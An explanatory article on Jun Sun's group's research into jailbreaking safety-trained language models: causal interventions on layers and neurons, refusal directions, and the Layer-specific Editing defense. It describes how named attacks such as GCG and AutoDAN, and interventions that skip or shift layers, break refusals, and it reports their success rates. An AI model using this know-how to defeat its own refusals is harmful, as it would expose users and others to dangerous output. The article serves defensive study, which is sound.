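# Jun Sun's research on language model safety: causality analysis and jailbreak defense

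## The question the group asks and the concepts it uses

Jun Sun is a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University. His research group studies why language models can still be made to answer harmful requests after safety training. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Widely used chat assistants are language models trained further to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Sun and his co-authors disable parts of a model, check whether it still refuses, and use the results to build defenses.

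Sun trained in software verification. According to the biography for his keynote *AI Safety through Programming?* (2025), he received his doctorate from the National University of Singapore in 2006, co-founded PAT, a model checker (a tool that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule), and moved to his present university in 2019. In his *Research Statement* of December 2023, Sun still called AI safety "a new area" for himself. He found it technically interesting and expected it to become more relevant. It also gave his older field, formal methods, real systems with properties worth checking. Formal methods prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements. Sun conceded in the same document that they still worked only for small programs and for a few large ones on which people had spent years, so a full proof about a network with billions of parameters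 is a long way off.

Neural networks are also hard to debug in the ordinary way. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can trace the causes back to a faulty line. Sun told Alvin Lee of the university's research office in an early 2022 interview that all the neurons in a network take part in producing the result, so one can only say that "every neuron is responsible". He therefore asked which neurons consistently contribute more to the wrong results.

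In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Bing Sun, Jun Sun, Long Pham and Jie Shi (2022) turned that question into a procedure. It estimates each neuron's causal effect on a fault, selects the top tenth of neurons and adjusts only their weights. On networks with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces a chosen output), the repair cut the trigger's success rate from over 98% to under 1%.

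Those networks were classifiers, far simpler than a chat model, but the group kept the plan of locating the responsible parts and then changing them. *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, December 2023) presented CASPER, a toolkit for measuring how much a language model's output depends on each part of the model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, May 2024) introduced a defense, Layer-specific Editing (LED), which retrains selected parts of the model. That paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference. *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, October 2024) described a detector of misbehavior and was presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, December 2025) surveyed the field and put the earlier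 methods into one framework. Wei Zhao and Zhe Li are the first two authors on three of the four papers, and Sun is the only person on all of them.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a stack of processing steps called layers. Llama-2-7B, one of the openly available models that the group tests, has 32 layers, and its larger sibling Llama-2-13B has 40. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, which the CASPER paper writes as

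v⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽ˡ⁾(v⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where D⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation that layer l performs and v⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of numbers it passes on. That list is the hidden state. In these papers a "neuron" is one position in the hidden state, a narrower use of the word than in much of the literature.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "Sorry", with a score of 2, and "Sure", with a score of 1, the probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. In the simplest method, which the LLMScan paper assumes, the model picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Many deployed systems instead draw each token at random according to the probabilities.

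A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. A refusal is just a continuation that begins with something like "I cannot". Because each token depends on the ones before it, the opening words strongly influence the rest, and a small change in the scores for the first token can determine whether the model refuses or answers in full.

The tendency to refuse comes from training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and after that stage it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. This training changes weights throughout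 the existing network and adds no separate component that checks requests. Developers do not choose which layers will produce refusals, so researchers need experiments to identify them.

### Jailbreaks and the prompts used to test them

The CASPER paper sorts prompts into three types and gives an example of each. Asking for the largest planet in the solar system is benign, and the model answers. Asking for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities is harmful, and Llama-2-13B replies that it cannot fulfill the request. The adversarial prompt is nearly the same harmful request with a string of characters from an attack program added to the end, and the model begins its answer with "Sure" and supplies the script. Since the user wants nearly the same thing in the last two cases, the model's refusal must depend on something other than what the user wants.

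Developers have still not closed this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which Sun contributed in an individual capacity, calls frontier systems "persistently vulnerable" to jailbreaks. It cites a 2025 study that gathered over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models.

Five published attacks recur in the group's tests:

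- GCG is a gradient-based search for a suffix to attach to the request.
- PAIR employs a second language model as the attacker.
- GPTFuzzer has a language model rework jailbreak templates that people wrote.
- DeepInception is a hand-designed template.
- AutoDAN refines whole prompts automatically and produces readable text.

The group's papers classify AutoDAN differently. The LED paper lists it with GCG among the gradient-based methods, while the 2025 survey puts it with attacks that use a language model to refine prompts. The survey's label is more useful for interpreting the results, because the effect of AutoDAN's prompts depends much less on any single token than the effect of GCG's prompts does.

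Most of the harmful requests come from two collections. AdvBench, which the creators of GCG released, contains plainly worded requests on subjects such as violence, illegal activity and violations of privacy. The 2025 survey uses 500 of them. The other collection comes from the Trojan Detection Competition 2023, which ended in November of that year. Entrants in its red-teaming tasks tried to overcome the safety training of a version of Llama 2. The group used harmful requests from the competition to test an attack and to build the LED defense.

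Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted prompts that produce a harmful answer. In the 2025 survey, another language model, GPT-4o, classifies which answers are harmful, and a stricter or looser judge would change the figures.

### The case for looking inside the model

Many defenses against jailbreaks existed by 2024, and the LED paper divides them into two kinds. Some check the input or output by looking for improbable strings of words, altering the prompt slightly to see whether the answer changes, or asking a language model whether the content is harmful. Others make a harmful answer less likely by adding a safety instruction to the prompt or adjusting the token scores while the model writes. Zhao and colleagues accept that these methods lower the success rate of attacks to some extent. But they object that an adaptive attack, one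 designed with knowledge of the defense, may still succeed, and that nobody yet understands how a model handles a harmful prompt. Without that understanding, they write, efforts to improve safety "may only scratch the surface". The 2025 survey states more firmly that the key to both explaining and mitigating jailbreaks "lies in uncovering the causal mechanisms" inside the model.

The argument seems weaker than its wording suggests. A filter can stop an attack even if its designer doesn't know why the model would have failed. Attackers can also study a defense built on the model's internals, so whether it holds up better has to be tested. But the group's case is strong when the goal is to change the model itself rather than only add checks around it, because that requires knowing which parts to change.

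Sun's solo writing is more general than the joint papers. In his *Research Statement*, Sun (2025) writes that the importance of AI safety and security "cannot be overstated" and lists evaluation, improvement and certification as his group's aims. In the abstract of his October 2025 keynote, he asks whether ideas from programming, such as specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does so, can still serve as a foundation for AI safety when the systems "often appear unprogrammable". He doesn't discuss jailbreaks in either text, and the argument for looking inside the model comes from the joint papers.

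### What it means to measure a cause

The papers borrow their notion of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a formal account of what determines what in a system. It consists of a set of variables X to be explained, a set U of outside influences taken as given, a function for each variable in X that computes its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over U.

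The 2022 repair paper illustrates the idea with a medicine. Taking it affects recovery, and a patient's age affects both recovery and who takes the medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 younger and 100 older patients. Without the medicine, 80% of the younger and 40% of the older recover, and the medicine adds 10 percentage points in either group. Only 20 of the younger patients take it, compared with 80 of the older. Then 58 of the 100 patients who take the medicine recover, compared with 72 of the 100 who don't. Comparing only these two recovery rates would wrongly suggest that the medicine does harm.

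Pearl's do-operator expresses the comparison that ought to replace this one. The expression do(x=1) means that someone sets x to 1 from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. With x for taking the medicine and y for recovery, the average causal effect is

ACE = E[y | do(x=1)] − E[y | do(x=0)]

where E stands for the average. If all 200 patients took the medicine, 70% would recover; if none did, 60% would. The average causal effect is plus 10 percentage points, where the naive comparison gave minus 14.

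A language model fits this scheme well because information flows through its layers in one direction. The layers' hidden states are the variables, each layer's computation is the function that links one to the next, and the inputs come from outside. A researcher can also run the model twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with a layer skipped or a neuron set to zero, and keep everything else the same. This comparison is impossible with a single patient, who cannot both take the medicine and not take it.

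Intervening in this way matters because a neuron's activity alone doesn't show whether it affects the output. If a neuron's value is high for every harmful prompt and low for every benign one, later layers may be using that value to produce the refusal, or the neuron may simply respond to violent vocabulary while the refusal arises by some other route. The recorded values look the same in both cases, but setting them to zero removes the refusal only in the first. Activity can also hide a neuron's importance, since a neuron whose value hardly varies from prompt to prompt will correlate with nothing, yet the output may collapse without it.

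Sun and colleagues used a similar argument in 2022 against locating faults by gradients, which they described as a method based on statistical correlation. That description is a little unfair, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in a neuron, which is a kind of intervention. Its weakness is that the response to a tiny change may not reliably predict what happens when the neuron is removed entirely.

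The group has not always been able to avoid relying on correlations. Testing every neuron separately takes too much computation, so in the 2025 framework Zhao and colleagues train a simple classifier on the hidden states to separate benign from harmful prompts, select the neurons to which it gives unusually large weights, and set them all to zero. They treat the size of a weight as a sign of causal influence. Strictly, only the last step provides causal evidence, and only about the selected neurons as a group.

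The formula for the average causal effect also needs adapting, because it is defined for an x that is either 0 or 1, whereas a neuron can take any value in a continuous range. Computing the effect in full for a large model would also take a great deal of computation. In CASPER, Zhao and colleagues therefore used an approximation called causal mediation analysis, in which they run the model normally, run it again with one part disabled, and compare the scores. A large difference shows that the output depends on that part, but not that the part has anything to do with safety, since a model may also stop refusing because the intervention has damaged it generally. Much of what the group found therefore depends on the comparison between harmful and benign prompts.

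## Measuring which layers and neurons a refusal depends on

To disable a layer in CASPER, Zhao and colleagues make it hand on what it received unchanged, so v⁽ˡ⁾ = v⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. To disable a neuron, they keep every layer and set that one position in the hidden state to zero. The absolute difference between the intact and the altered model's outputs is the part's effect on that prompt, and the mean over m prompts is the average indirect effect (AIE):

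AIE = (1/m) Σ |N(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ)|

N(xᵢ) is the intact model's output for prompt xᵢ, and M(xᵢ) is the altered model's. As an invented example, suppose skipping a layer lowers the score of the answer's first word from 0.9 to 0.4 on one prompt and raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 on another. The AIE is then (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. Because the formula ignores the sign of each change, a layer that promotes refusals and a layer that suppresses them can get the same AIE.

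The paper calls these outputs logits, but the published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they are likely to be probabilities. The difference matters for the main result.

### One dominant layer

A second statistic, kurtosis, shows whether a few layers have far more effect than the rest:

Kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((AIEᵢ − mean AIE) / s)⁴

where n is the number of layers and s is the standard deviation of their AIE values. The fourth power lets extreme values dominate the sum. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

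CASPER cannot skip the first of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers for technical reasons, which leaves 39. Imagine that one of these has an effect of 1 and the other 38 have none. The mean is 1/39 and the standard deviation is about 0.158, so the one active layer lies about 6.16 standard deviations above the mean. Its term in the sum is 6.16⁴, or roughly 1,444, and dividing by 39 gives a kurtosis of about 37.0. No set of 39 values can score higher. With two equally active layers the figure would fall to about 17.6. (The paper gives neither number, but both follow from its formula.)

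Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on 25 prompts of each type. The average kurtosis was 6.58 for benign prompts, 3.16 for adversarial prompts and 35.63 for harmful ones. So for nearly every harmful prompt, one layer must have produced almost all of the measured effect. That was layer 3, the model's fourth layer, since layer numbers in CASPER start at zero.

The contrast is probably exaggerated, though. On harmful prompts, the intact model gave the first word of its refusal a probability of about 0.99, and a probability that close to 1 hardly changes unless the underlying logits shift a lot. With a vocabulary of two words, lowering the first word's logit by 2 cuts its probability from 50% to 12% if the two logits started equal, but only from 99.3% to 95.3% if the first started 5 higher. Most layers will therefore look inactive on harmful prompts even if they affect the logits as much as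 they do on benign ones, which raises the kurtosis.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by converting the probability p of a refusal into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In CASPER's published example, the refusal's opening score was 0.998 with every layer in place, 0.990 without layer 20 and 0.374 without layer 3. Measured in probability, layer 3 had 78 times the effect of layer 20, but converting the same scores to log-odds reduces the ratio to about four. Layer 3 still stands out, but the other layers no longer appear to have almost no effect.

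### What happened without that layer

Without layer 3, Llama-2-13B still refused the harmful request, but it opened with "Sorry" instead of "I cannot", so some of the drop in the score may reflect a change of wording. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of a model's characteristic refusal openings, which partly addresses this problem.

When given the benign prompt, which asked for the largest planet, the model without layer 3 greeted the user and then declined to give answers that were "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Zhao and colleagues conclude that layer 3 discriminates between harmful and harmless prompts, and that without it the model misclassified the question as harmful. But they ran every model with Llama 2's standard system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), which contains the same list of adjectives. The damaged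 model may instead have failed to process the question and responded to the system prompt.

A safety function is even harder to separate from a general one in the other two models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B (a chat model derived from Llama-2-13B). Layer 1 was the dominant layer in both. Skipping it made Llama-2-7B print a string of zeros and Vicuna-13B a string of ones, for benign and harmful prompts alike. Zhao and colleagues suggest that layer 1 both extracts basic features from the text and detects whether it is harmful. The strings of digits look like general damage to the model, so they support only the first of these roles.

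Some of the other layers had odd, specific effects. Without layer 39, Llama-2-13B named Earth as the largest planet, and without layer 4, Vicuna-13B gave the right answer in Japanese.

### Does safety training overfit?

Zhao and colleagues argue that safety training makes a model overfit in its refusals, meaning that it learns the training examples too narrowly and does badly on new ones. In their account, one early layer learns to recognize the kind of harmful prompt found in the training data, and adversarial prompts get through because they don't trigger that layer.

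The kurtosis scores fit this account. The model's response to a harmful prompt depends heavily on one layer, whereas its response to the adversarial version, which differs mainly by a suffix, depends on many. The account also agrees with an earlier hypothesis by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the general training before it.

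However, the experiment doesn't test for overfitting, which would require comparing harmful prompts from the model's safety training with harmful prompts that weren't in it. Zhao and colleagues don't show that any of their 25 harmful prompts came from Llama 2's training data. If the prompts were new to the model, its refusals would be evidence that safety training had generalized. They also didn't measure Llama 2 before its safety training, so layer 3 may already have dominated at that point. And 25 prompts of each type on one model are limited evidence for a claim about safety training in general.

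The paper also presents an attack based on this idea. The abstract reports a 100% success rate on the red-teaming tasks of the 2023 competition, but the paper's table gives 52% on Llama-2-13B, 67% on Llama-2-7B, 94% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, another open chat model. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. GCG, an attack that isn't based on the overfitting theory, had success rates between 34% and 91% on the same four models. The new attack did better on each of them, but that is weak evidence for the theory, since an attack can work for reasons other than the ones its designers had in mind.

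### The neuron at position 2100

Most neurons in Llama-2-13B had an AIE near zero, but neuron 2100 had an AIE close to 1. Vicuna-13B had a dominant neuron at the same position, and Llama-2-7B had one at position 2533.

Zhao and colleagues then varied neuron 2100 from zero to six times its normal value while the model answered a harmful prompt. Above about 70% of the normal value, the response did not change. Between roughly 50% and 70%, the model gave a generic refusal, and below 50% it produced gibberish. They had several conjectures about why such a neuron exists but no good answer.

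Two months later, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the same positions in work that was not about safety. The group, led by Mingjie Sun at Carnegie Mellon University, found that a handful of values in the hidden state are far larger than the rest. These values are at positions 2100 and 4743 in Llama-2-13B, and at 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B. The largest value in Llama-2-7B was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2.

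The group then tested what these values do by setting them to zero in Llama-2-13B. Average accuracy on five standard question sets fell from 71.9% to 37.5%, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Setting the same values to their usual average did no harm, and neither did zeroing an equal number of ordinary values. So the model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular prompt. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compare them to the fixed constants that many neural networks add at each step.

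It seems fairly clear that neuron 2100 supports the model's general ability to process language and has no special role in safety. CASPER's own results support this, because the neuron's AIE was exceptionally high on benign prompts too. The massive values also appear in the Llama 2 models that have had no chat or safety training.

The same finding may cast doubt on the dominant layers. Massive activations first appear in the fourth layer of Llama-2-13B and the second layer of Llama-2-7B, which are layers 3 and 1 in CASPER's numbering. Perhaps skipping those layers stops the values from forming and damages the model generally. Neither group tested this, and the match is imperfect. Vicuna-13B derives from Llama-2-13B, so its dominant layer should also have been layer 3, but it was layer 1. In CASPER's results, neuron 2100 also had a large effect one or two layers before the massive values emerge.

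Later work has explained more of the mechanism. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University (2026) traced the massive values to one or two early steps of computation. Middle layers carry the values forward and late layers cancel them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input position controls whether the values form. When they lowered that input far enough in Llama-3.2-1B, the massive values disappeared and attention to the first token dropped sharply within a narrow range. This resembles the sudden change found with CASPER at neuron 2100. Why training gives this role to one position and not another is still unexplained.

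### Measuring again in 2025

Zhao and colleagues revisited the question with a better measure in their December 2025 survey. GPT-4o judged whether the altered model's answer was harmful, so a model that printed zeros counted as safe, and general damage was no longer mistaken for an effect on safety. They removed runs of consecutive layers, much as the group had done when choosing layers for LED. In a second test they disabled selected neurons in all layers at once, and in a third they shifted the hidden states from the harmful average toward the benign one. All three models refused every prompt before these changes.

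| Intervention | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a run of layers | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Setting selected neurons to zero | 46.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Shifting hidden states in all layers | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates after each intervention. The first row is not comparable with the other two, because a prompt counted as a success if removing any run of layers produced a harmful answer. A model with 32 layers has 150 runs of one to five layers. If a judge wrongly labeled 1% of answers harmful and its errors were independent, it would record a success on 78% of prompts after 150 tries. The real error rate may be much lower, and the survey doesn't give the longest run it tried. Still, the first row's figure of over 90% comes from searching across many runs and doesn't describe the effect of removing any one fixed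 set of layers.

The location of the layer runs whose removal broke the refusal is more convincing evidence, since random errors by the judge would not cluster in one part of the network. Each layer of Llama-2-7B was scored by the share of prompts for which it belonged to such a run. The share peaked at about 0.76 for layer 2, fell steeply through layer 5, and was close to zero beyond layer 13. The method locates the important layers somewhat imprecisely, because it credits every layer in a run even if only one of them mattered.

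The survey's results also conflict with the 2023 results. The survey appears to number the layers from 1 to 32. If so, its layer 2 is CASPER's layer 1, and removing that layer made Llama-2-7B print zeros. It's hard to see how removing the same layer could so often lead to a coherent harmful answer. A difference in how the two experiments number or skip layers might explain the conflict.

The neuron results are less informative about location. Neurons were selected if their classifier weights were more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and the paper concludes that only 1–2% of neurons are critical to safety. But about 1.2% of values on a bell curve lie beyond that cutoff, so the small share is largely a product of the threshold. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the selected neurons only in layers 2–8 gave a success rate of 10.8%, compared with 8.0% for layers 12–18 and 0.4% for layers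 22–28. Disabling them in all layers gave 46.8%, so the effect depends on neurons spread through much of the network.

Shifting the hidden states only in layers 2–8 of Llama-2-7B gave 66.8%, and shifting them only in layers 22–28 still gave 54.8%, although removing those late layers had almost no effect. These results are compatible because removing a layer tests whether the model needs the computation done there, while shifting the hidden state tests whether a change at that point can still alter the answer. Recognition of a harmful request may happen mostly in the early layers, but the later layers carry the result forward, and an intervention can overwrite it there.

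### Refusal as a direction

Arditi and colleagues had reached a similar view of hidden states in 2024, in which each state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate "refusal direction". In each of 13 open chat models, erasing the hidden states' component along one such direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

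This experiment also tested the altered models on general benchmarks, which CASPER did not do. Their scores fell by less than 1% on average, excluding a truthfulness test that overlaps with topics models tend to refuse. Erasing the direction therefore interfered with refusal while doing little other damage, whereas skipping layer 1 of Llama-2-7B destroyed its ability to write. However, the direction does not fully explain refusal. With its standard system prompt, the altered Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt.

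Arditi and colleagues took their most effective directions from later layers than CASPER would suggest. Counting from zero, these were layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 26 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. This is compatible with the early peak in the survey, because a signal may be easiest to manipulate in a later layer than the one where the model first computes it.

They also made the comparison the overfitting claim needed, with models that had no safety training, but they measured the refusal direction and not layer effects. In four models from before chat training, hidden states on harmful prompts already aligned with the refusal direction found in the chat-trained versions, and hidden states on harmless prompts aligned much less. From this they infer that safety training connects refusals to a representation the model already has. The strongest version of the overfitting claim requires safety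 training to build a new detector from its example prompts, but on this account it doesn't have to. The connection could still be too narrow. In a small test on one model, a single adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the direction and drew the attention of key components away from the harmful instruction.

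## Editing selected layers so that refusals hold

Refusals seem to depend heavily on early layers, so retraining those layers might make refusals harder to break. Layer-specific Editing (LED), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is based on this idea. LED adjusts the weights of some early and middle layers until the hidden states near the end of the model decode to a refusal. It trains only on plainly worded harmful requests, so any resistance to jailbreaks has to come from generalization.

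### Choosing the layers to edit

LED starts by removing blocks of consecutive layers and checking whether the shortened model still refuses. A block can start at any layer except layer 0 and can span about half the model. GPT-4 judges whether each answer is harmful. If it is, every layer in the removed block gets one count, and the layers with the most counts over all prompts become the safety layers.

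If harmful answers occurred at random, this way of counting would give the middle layers the highest counts. In a 32-layer model, the published algorithm tries about 400 blocks per prompt, and layer 10 belongs to 125 of them while layer 1 belongs to only 17. But when Zhao and colleagues ran 100 AdvBench prompts through four models, the counts clustered in the early layers, with almost none in the later ones. The counting method therefore probably doesn't explain the concentration in early layers.

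The exact layers are less certain. LED's top three layers for Llama-2-7B were 4, 5 and 6, but a similar count in the 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues peaked at layer 2.

Without a system prompt, Mistral-7B, an open model with little safety training, answered 64.8% of plain harmful requests. The researchers added a safety instruction to the prompts for Mistral and Vicuna so that these models would refuse. Some of the safety layers they found may therefore process that instruction and play no special part in recognizing harm.

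LED then adds a few layers that contribute little to refusals, to involve more of the model in the defense. The algorithm appears to pick these at random, but the experiments used layers 13, 14 and 15 in both edited models.

### Finding the toxic layers

During a successful jailbreak, the last layer produces a harmful answer, but the layers before it may not all favor that answer. To find out which ones do, Zhao and colleagues compute token scores from each layer's hidden state, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The toxic score of layer l is

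T(l) = sₗ(t) / max(sₗ)

where t is the harmful token that the complete model produced, sₗ(t) is the score that layer l gives it, and max(sₗ) is the highest score that the layer gives to any token. In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the complete model answered "Sure". The toxic score is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Layers that average more than 0.5 count as toxic, so this one would qualify even though its own first choice is to refuse.

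The algorithm in the appendix uses a different rule. It collects tokens from the model's refusals, divides the highest score among them by the layer's highest score overall, and selects the layers where this "safety score" is below 0.5. In the paper's example, "Sorry" has the highest score, so the safety score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 and the algorithm does not select the layer, whereas the other rule does. The results would also differ for a layer that decodes to an unrelated word, as early layers often do. Its toxic and safety scores would both be low, so only the algorithm would select it. The conference version doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Zhao and colleagues describe a figure as showing toxic scores while its axis is labeled "Safety Score".

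The confusion may have had little practical effect, because the target layers in both edited models were the last three (29, 30 and 31).

A side experiment gives some support for targeting late layers. The authors took 50 adversarial prompts made with GCG and AutoDAN and changed a few tokens at a time to get a harmful version that the model refused and a benign version that it answered. They compared the model's hidden states on all three versions. Through layer 10, the hidden states were very similar. From layer 11 on, those for the benign version differed clearly from the other two, but those for the harmful and adversarial versions stayed close until the late layers. They infer that jailbreaks mainly interfere with later layers.

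That is hard to reconcile with the CASPER paper's explanation that adversarial prompts get through because they don't trigger an early layer that detects harm. If that layer had failed to detect the harm, the adversarial prompts' hidden states in the middle layers should have been more like those of the benign prompts. The evidence is only suggestive, though. The harmful and adversarial versions contain the same request, so their hidden states may be similar because of the shared topic.

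### Training toward a refusal

The third step changes the weights. For a harmful prompt X, a safe answer Y and the hidden state hₜ of toxic layer t, the loss is

L = −log P(Y | X, hₜ)

P is the probability of the safe answer when decoded from that hidden state. The loss is about 4.6 when this probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%, so reducing the loss makes a refusal more likely when layer t is decoded. For each target layer, the algorithm computes the hidden state that would yield the safe answer, then updates every edited layer to move the model toward that state. This can work because a change in layer 4 alters the input to every later layer. The algorithm doesn't specify how to calculate the update, but Zhao and colleagues describe it in their survey as gradient-based optimization.

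The loss contains no term for benign prompts, so it doesn't penalize a model that refuses everything. Whether the edited model stays helpful depends on which layers change and by how much.

LED leaves harmful knowledge in the model and trains the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues decided against retraining layers 29 to 31, which favor the harmful answer, because they think removing all the harmful knowledge from those layers is impractical. Nobody can list every prompt that draws the knowledge out, and a new attack might retrieve whatever an edit had missed. They acknowledge that leaving the knowledge in place is a limitation, and they leave open where it is and how to erase it. Their argument also counts against LED to some extent, because without a complete list of dangerous prompts, nobody can be sure that the new refusals cover them all.

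*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) describes a later defense, Layer-AdvPatcher, that does edit the toxic layers. It uses those layers to generate harmful examples, then trains the same layers to unlearn them. The edits are confined to these layers to avoid damaging the model's general knowledge, but according to the paper, this restriction makes it hard to eliminate harmful output.

### Which edits worked

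For the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts from the Trojan Detection Competition to find the safety layers, then paired the same prompts with safe answers to train the model. They used another 500 adversarial prompts to find the toxic layers. They edited layers 2–6 and 13–15 in Mistral-7B, and layers 4–6 and 13–15 in Llama-2-7B. They tested with jailbreaks made from AdvBench requests and report that the AdvBench and competition collections share no similar prompts.

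The paper concludes that LED "does not require any adversarial samples". This is true of the training step, but the procedure needs adversarial samples to choose which layers to target. A user could perhaps skip that search and target the last three layers, since it selected those layers for both models.

The authors then edited different sets of layers in Mistral-7B. The table gives the success rate of four attacks and the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10.

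| Edited layers | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

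Editing eight early layers gave the best defense on three of the four attacks but reduced helpfulness the most. Editing the mix of early and middle layers defended almost as well and kept the MT-Bench score at 7.08. The authors attribute the larger loss to over-refusal, meaning that the model became too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That may be right, but MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary questions about subjects such as writing, reasoning and coding, so the lower score could also reflect general damage to the model. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound harmful would distinguish between these explanations.

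The single-layer results are more surprising. Layer 13 was not a safety layer, and was included because it contributed little to refusals. Yet editing it alone cut the average success rate over the four attacks from 96% to 25%, and harmed helpfulness less than editing layer 4, which cut the rate to 21%. The paper interprets the results as confirming the crucial role of early layers. It seems at least as plausible that an edit works wherever enough layers remain between it and the output for the change to take effect. Layer 26 is only three layers before the first target, which would explain why editing it did so little.

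Other rows also fit poorly with the idea that the safety layers are what matters. Editing layers 2–6 together with 26–28 gave worse results than editing layer 4 alone on three of the four attacks, although the larger set includes layer 4 and all the other safety layers. The table has no row for layers 2–6 alone, so it can't show how much it helps to edit layers 13–15 as well.

### Does finding a behavior show where to edit it?

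Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already studied this question for facts. They tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, on 652 facts that it completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then copied hidden states from a run without noise into a few neighboring layers. If this restored the right answer, those layers carried the information. Next they used the editing method ROME to write a false version of the fact into a single layer, and measured how much the probability of the false answer rose.

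Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact was a poor guide to where to edit it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between how strongly the layer carried a fact and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this to only 94.8%. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with similar results. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information gathered in others, so a fact can be changed in many places besides where it is stored.

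The LED results look much like those of Hase and colleagues. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since editing layer 26 worked poorly, but an edit also worked well in a layer that the removal experiment had not selected. The parallel isn't exact, because Hase and colleagues compared locations fact by fact, while LED averages over many prompts, and a refusal may not behave like a fact. On average, the location method that Hase and colleagues tested did point to a good layer for editing. However, ROME also succeeded more than 96% of the time in every other layer they tested except the last, so the method was little help in choosing a layer.

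In *EVA* (2026), the best layer for a safety edit in a model built on Qwen2.5-7B was layer 8, which was already known as a critical layer. The defense takes its critical layers from tools for editing models' knowledge in general. The match suggests that some layers are good places to edit whatever the content, but it doesn't show that safety is located there.

The method researchers use to locate a behavior may matter more than whether they locate it at all. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that choosing components by their effect on the output often gave edits no better than retraining the whole model. When they instead edited the layers that look up a fact for later layers to put into words, the old answers were harder to recover by rephrasing the question or training the model further. LED's removal experiment measures layers by their effect on the final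 answer, so it is the type of method that did poorly.

The best evidence that locating the right weights helps comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to store invented personal details in known weights, then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the most precise existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses. A simple method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915, and far fewer addresses resurfaced after further training than with two of the three existing methods. Nobody has comparable ground truth for refusals, because developers don't confine them to chosen weights.

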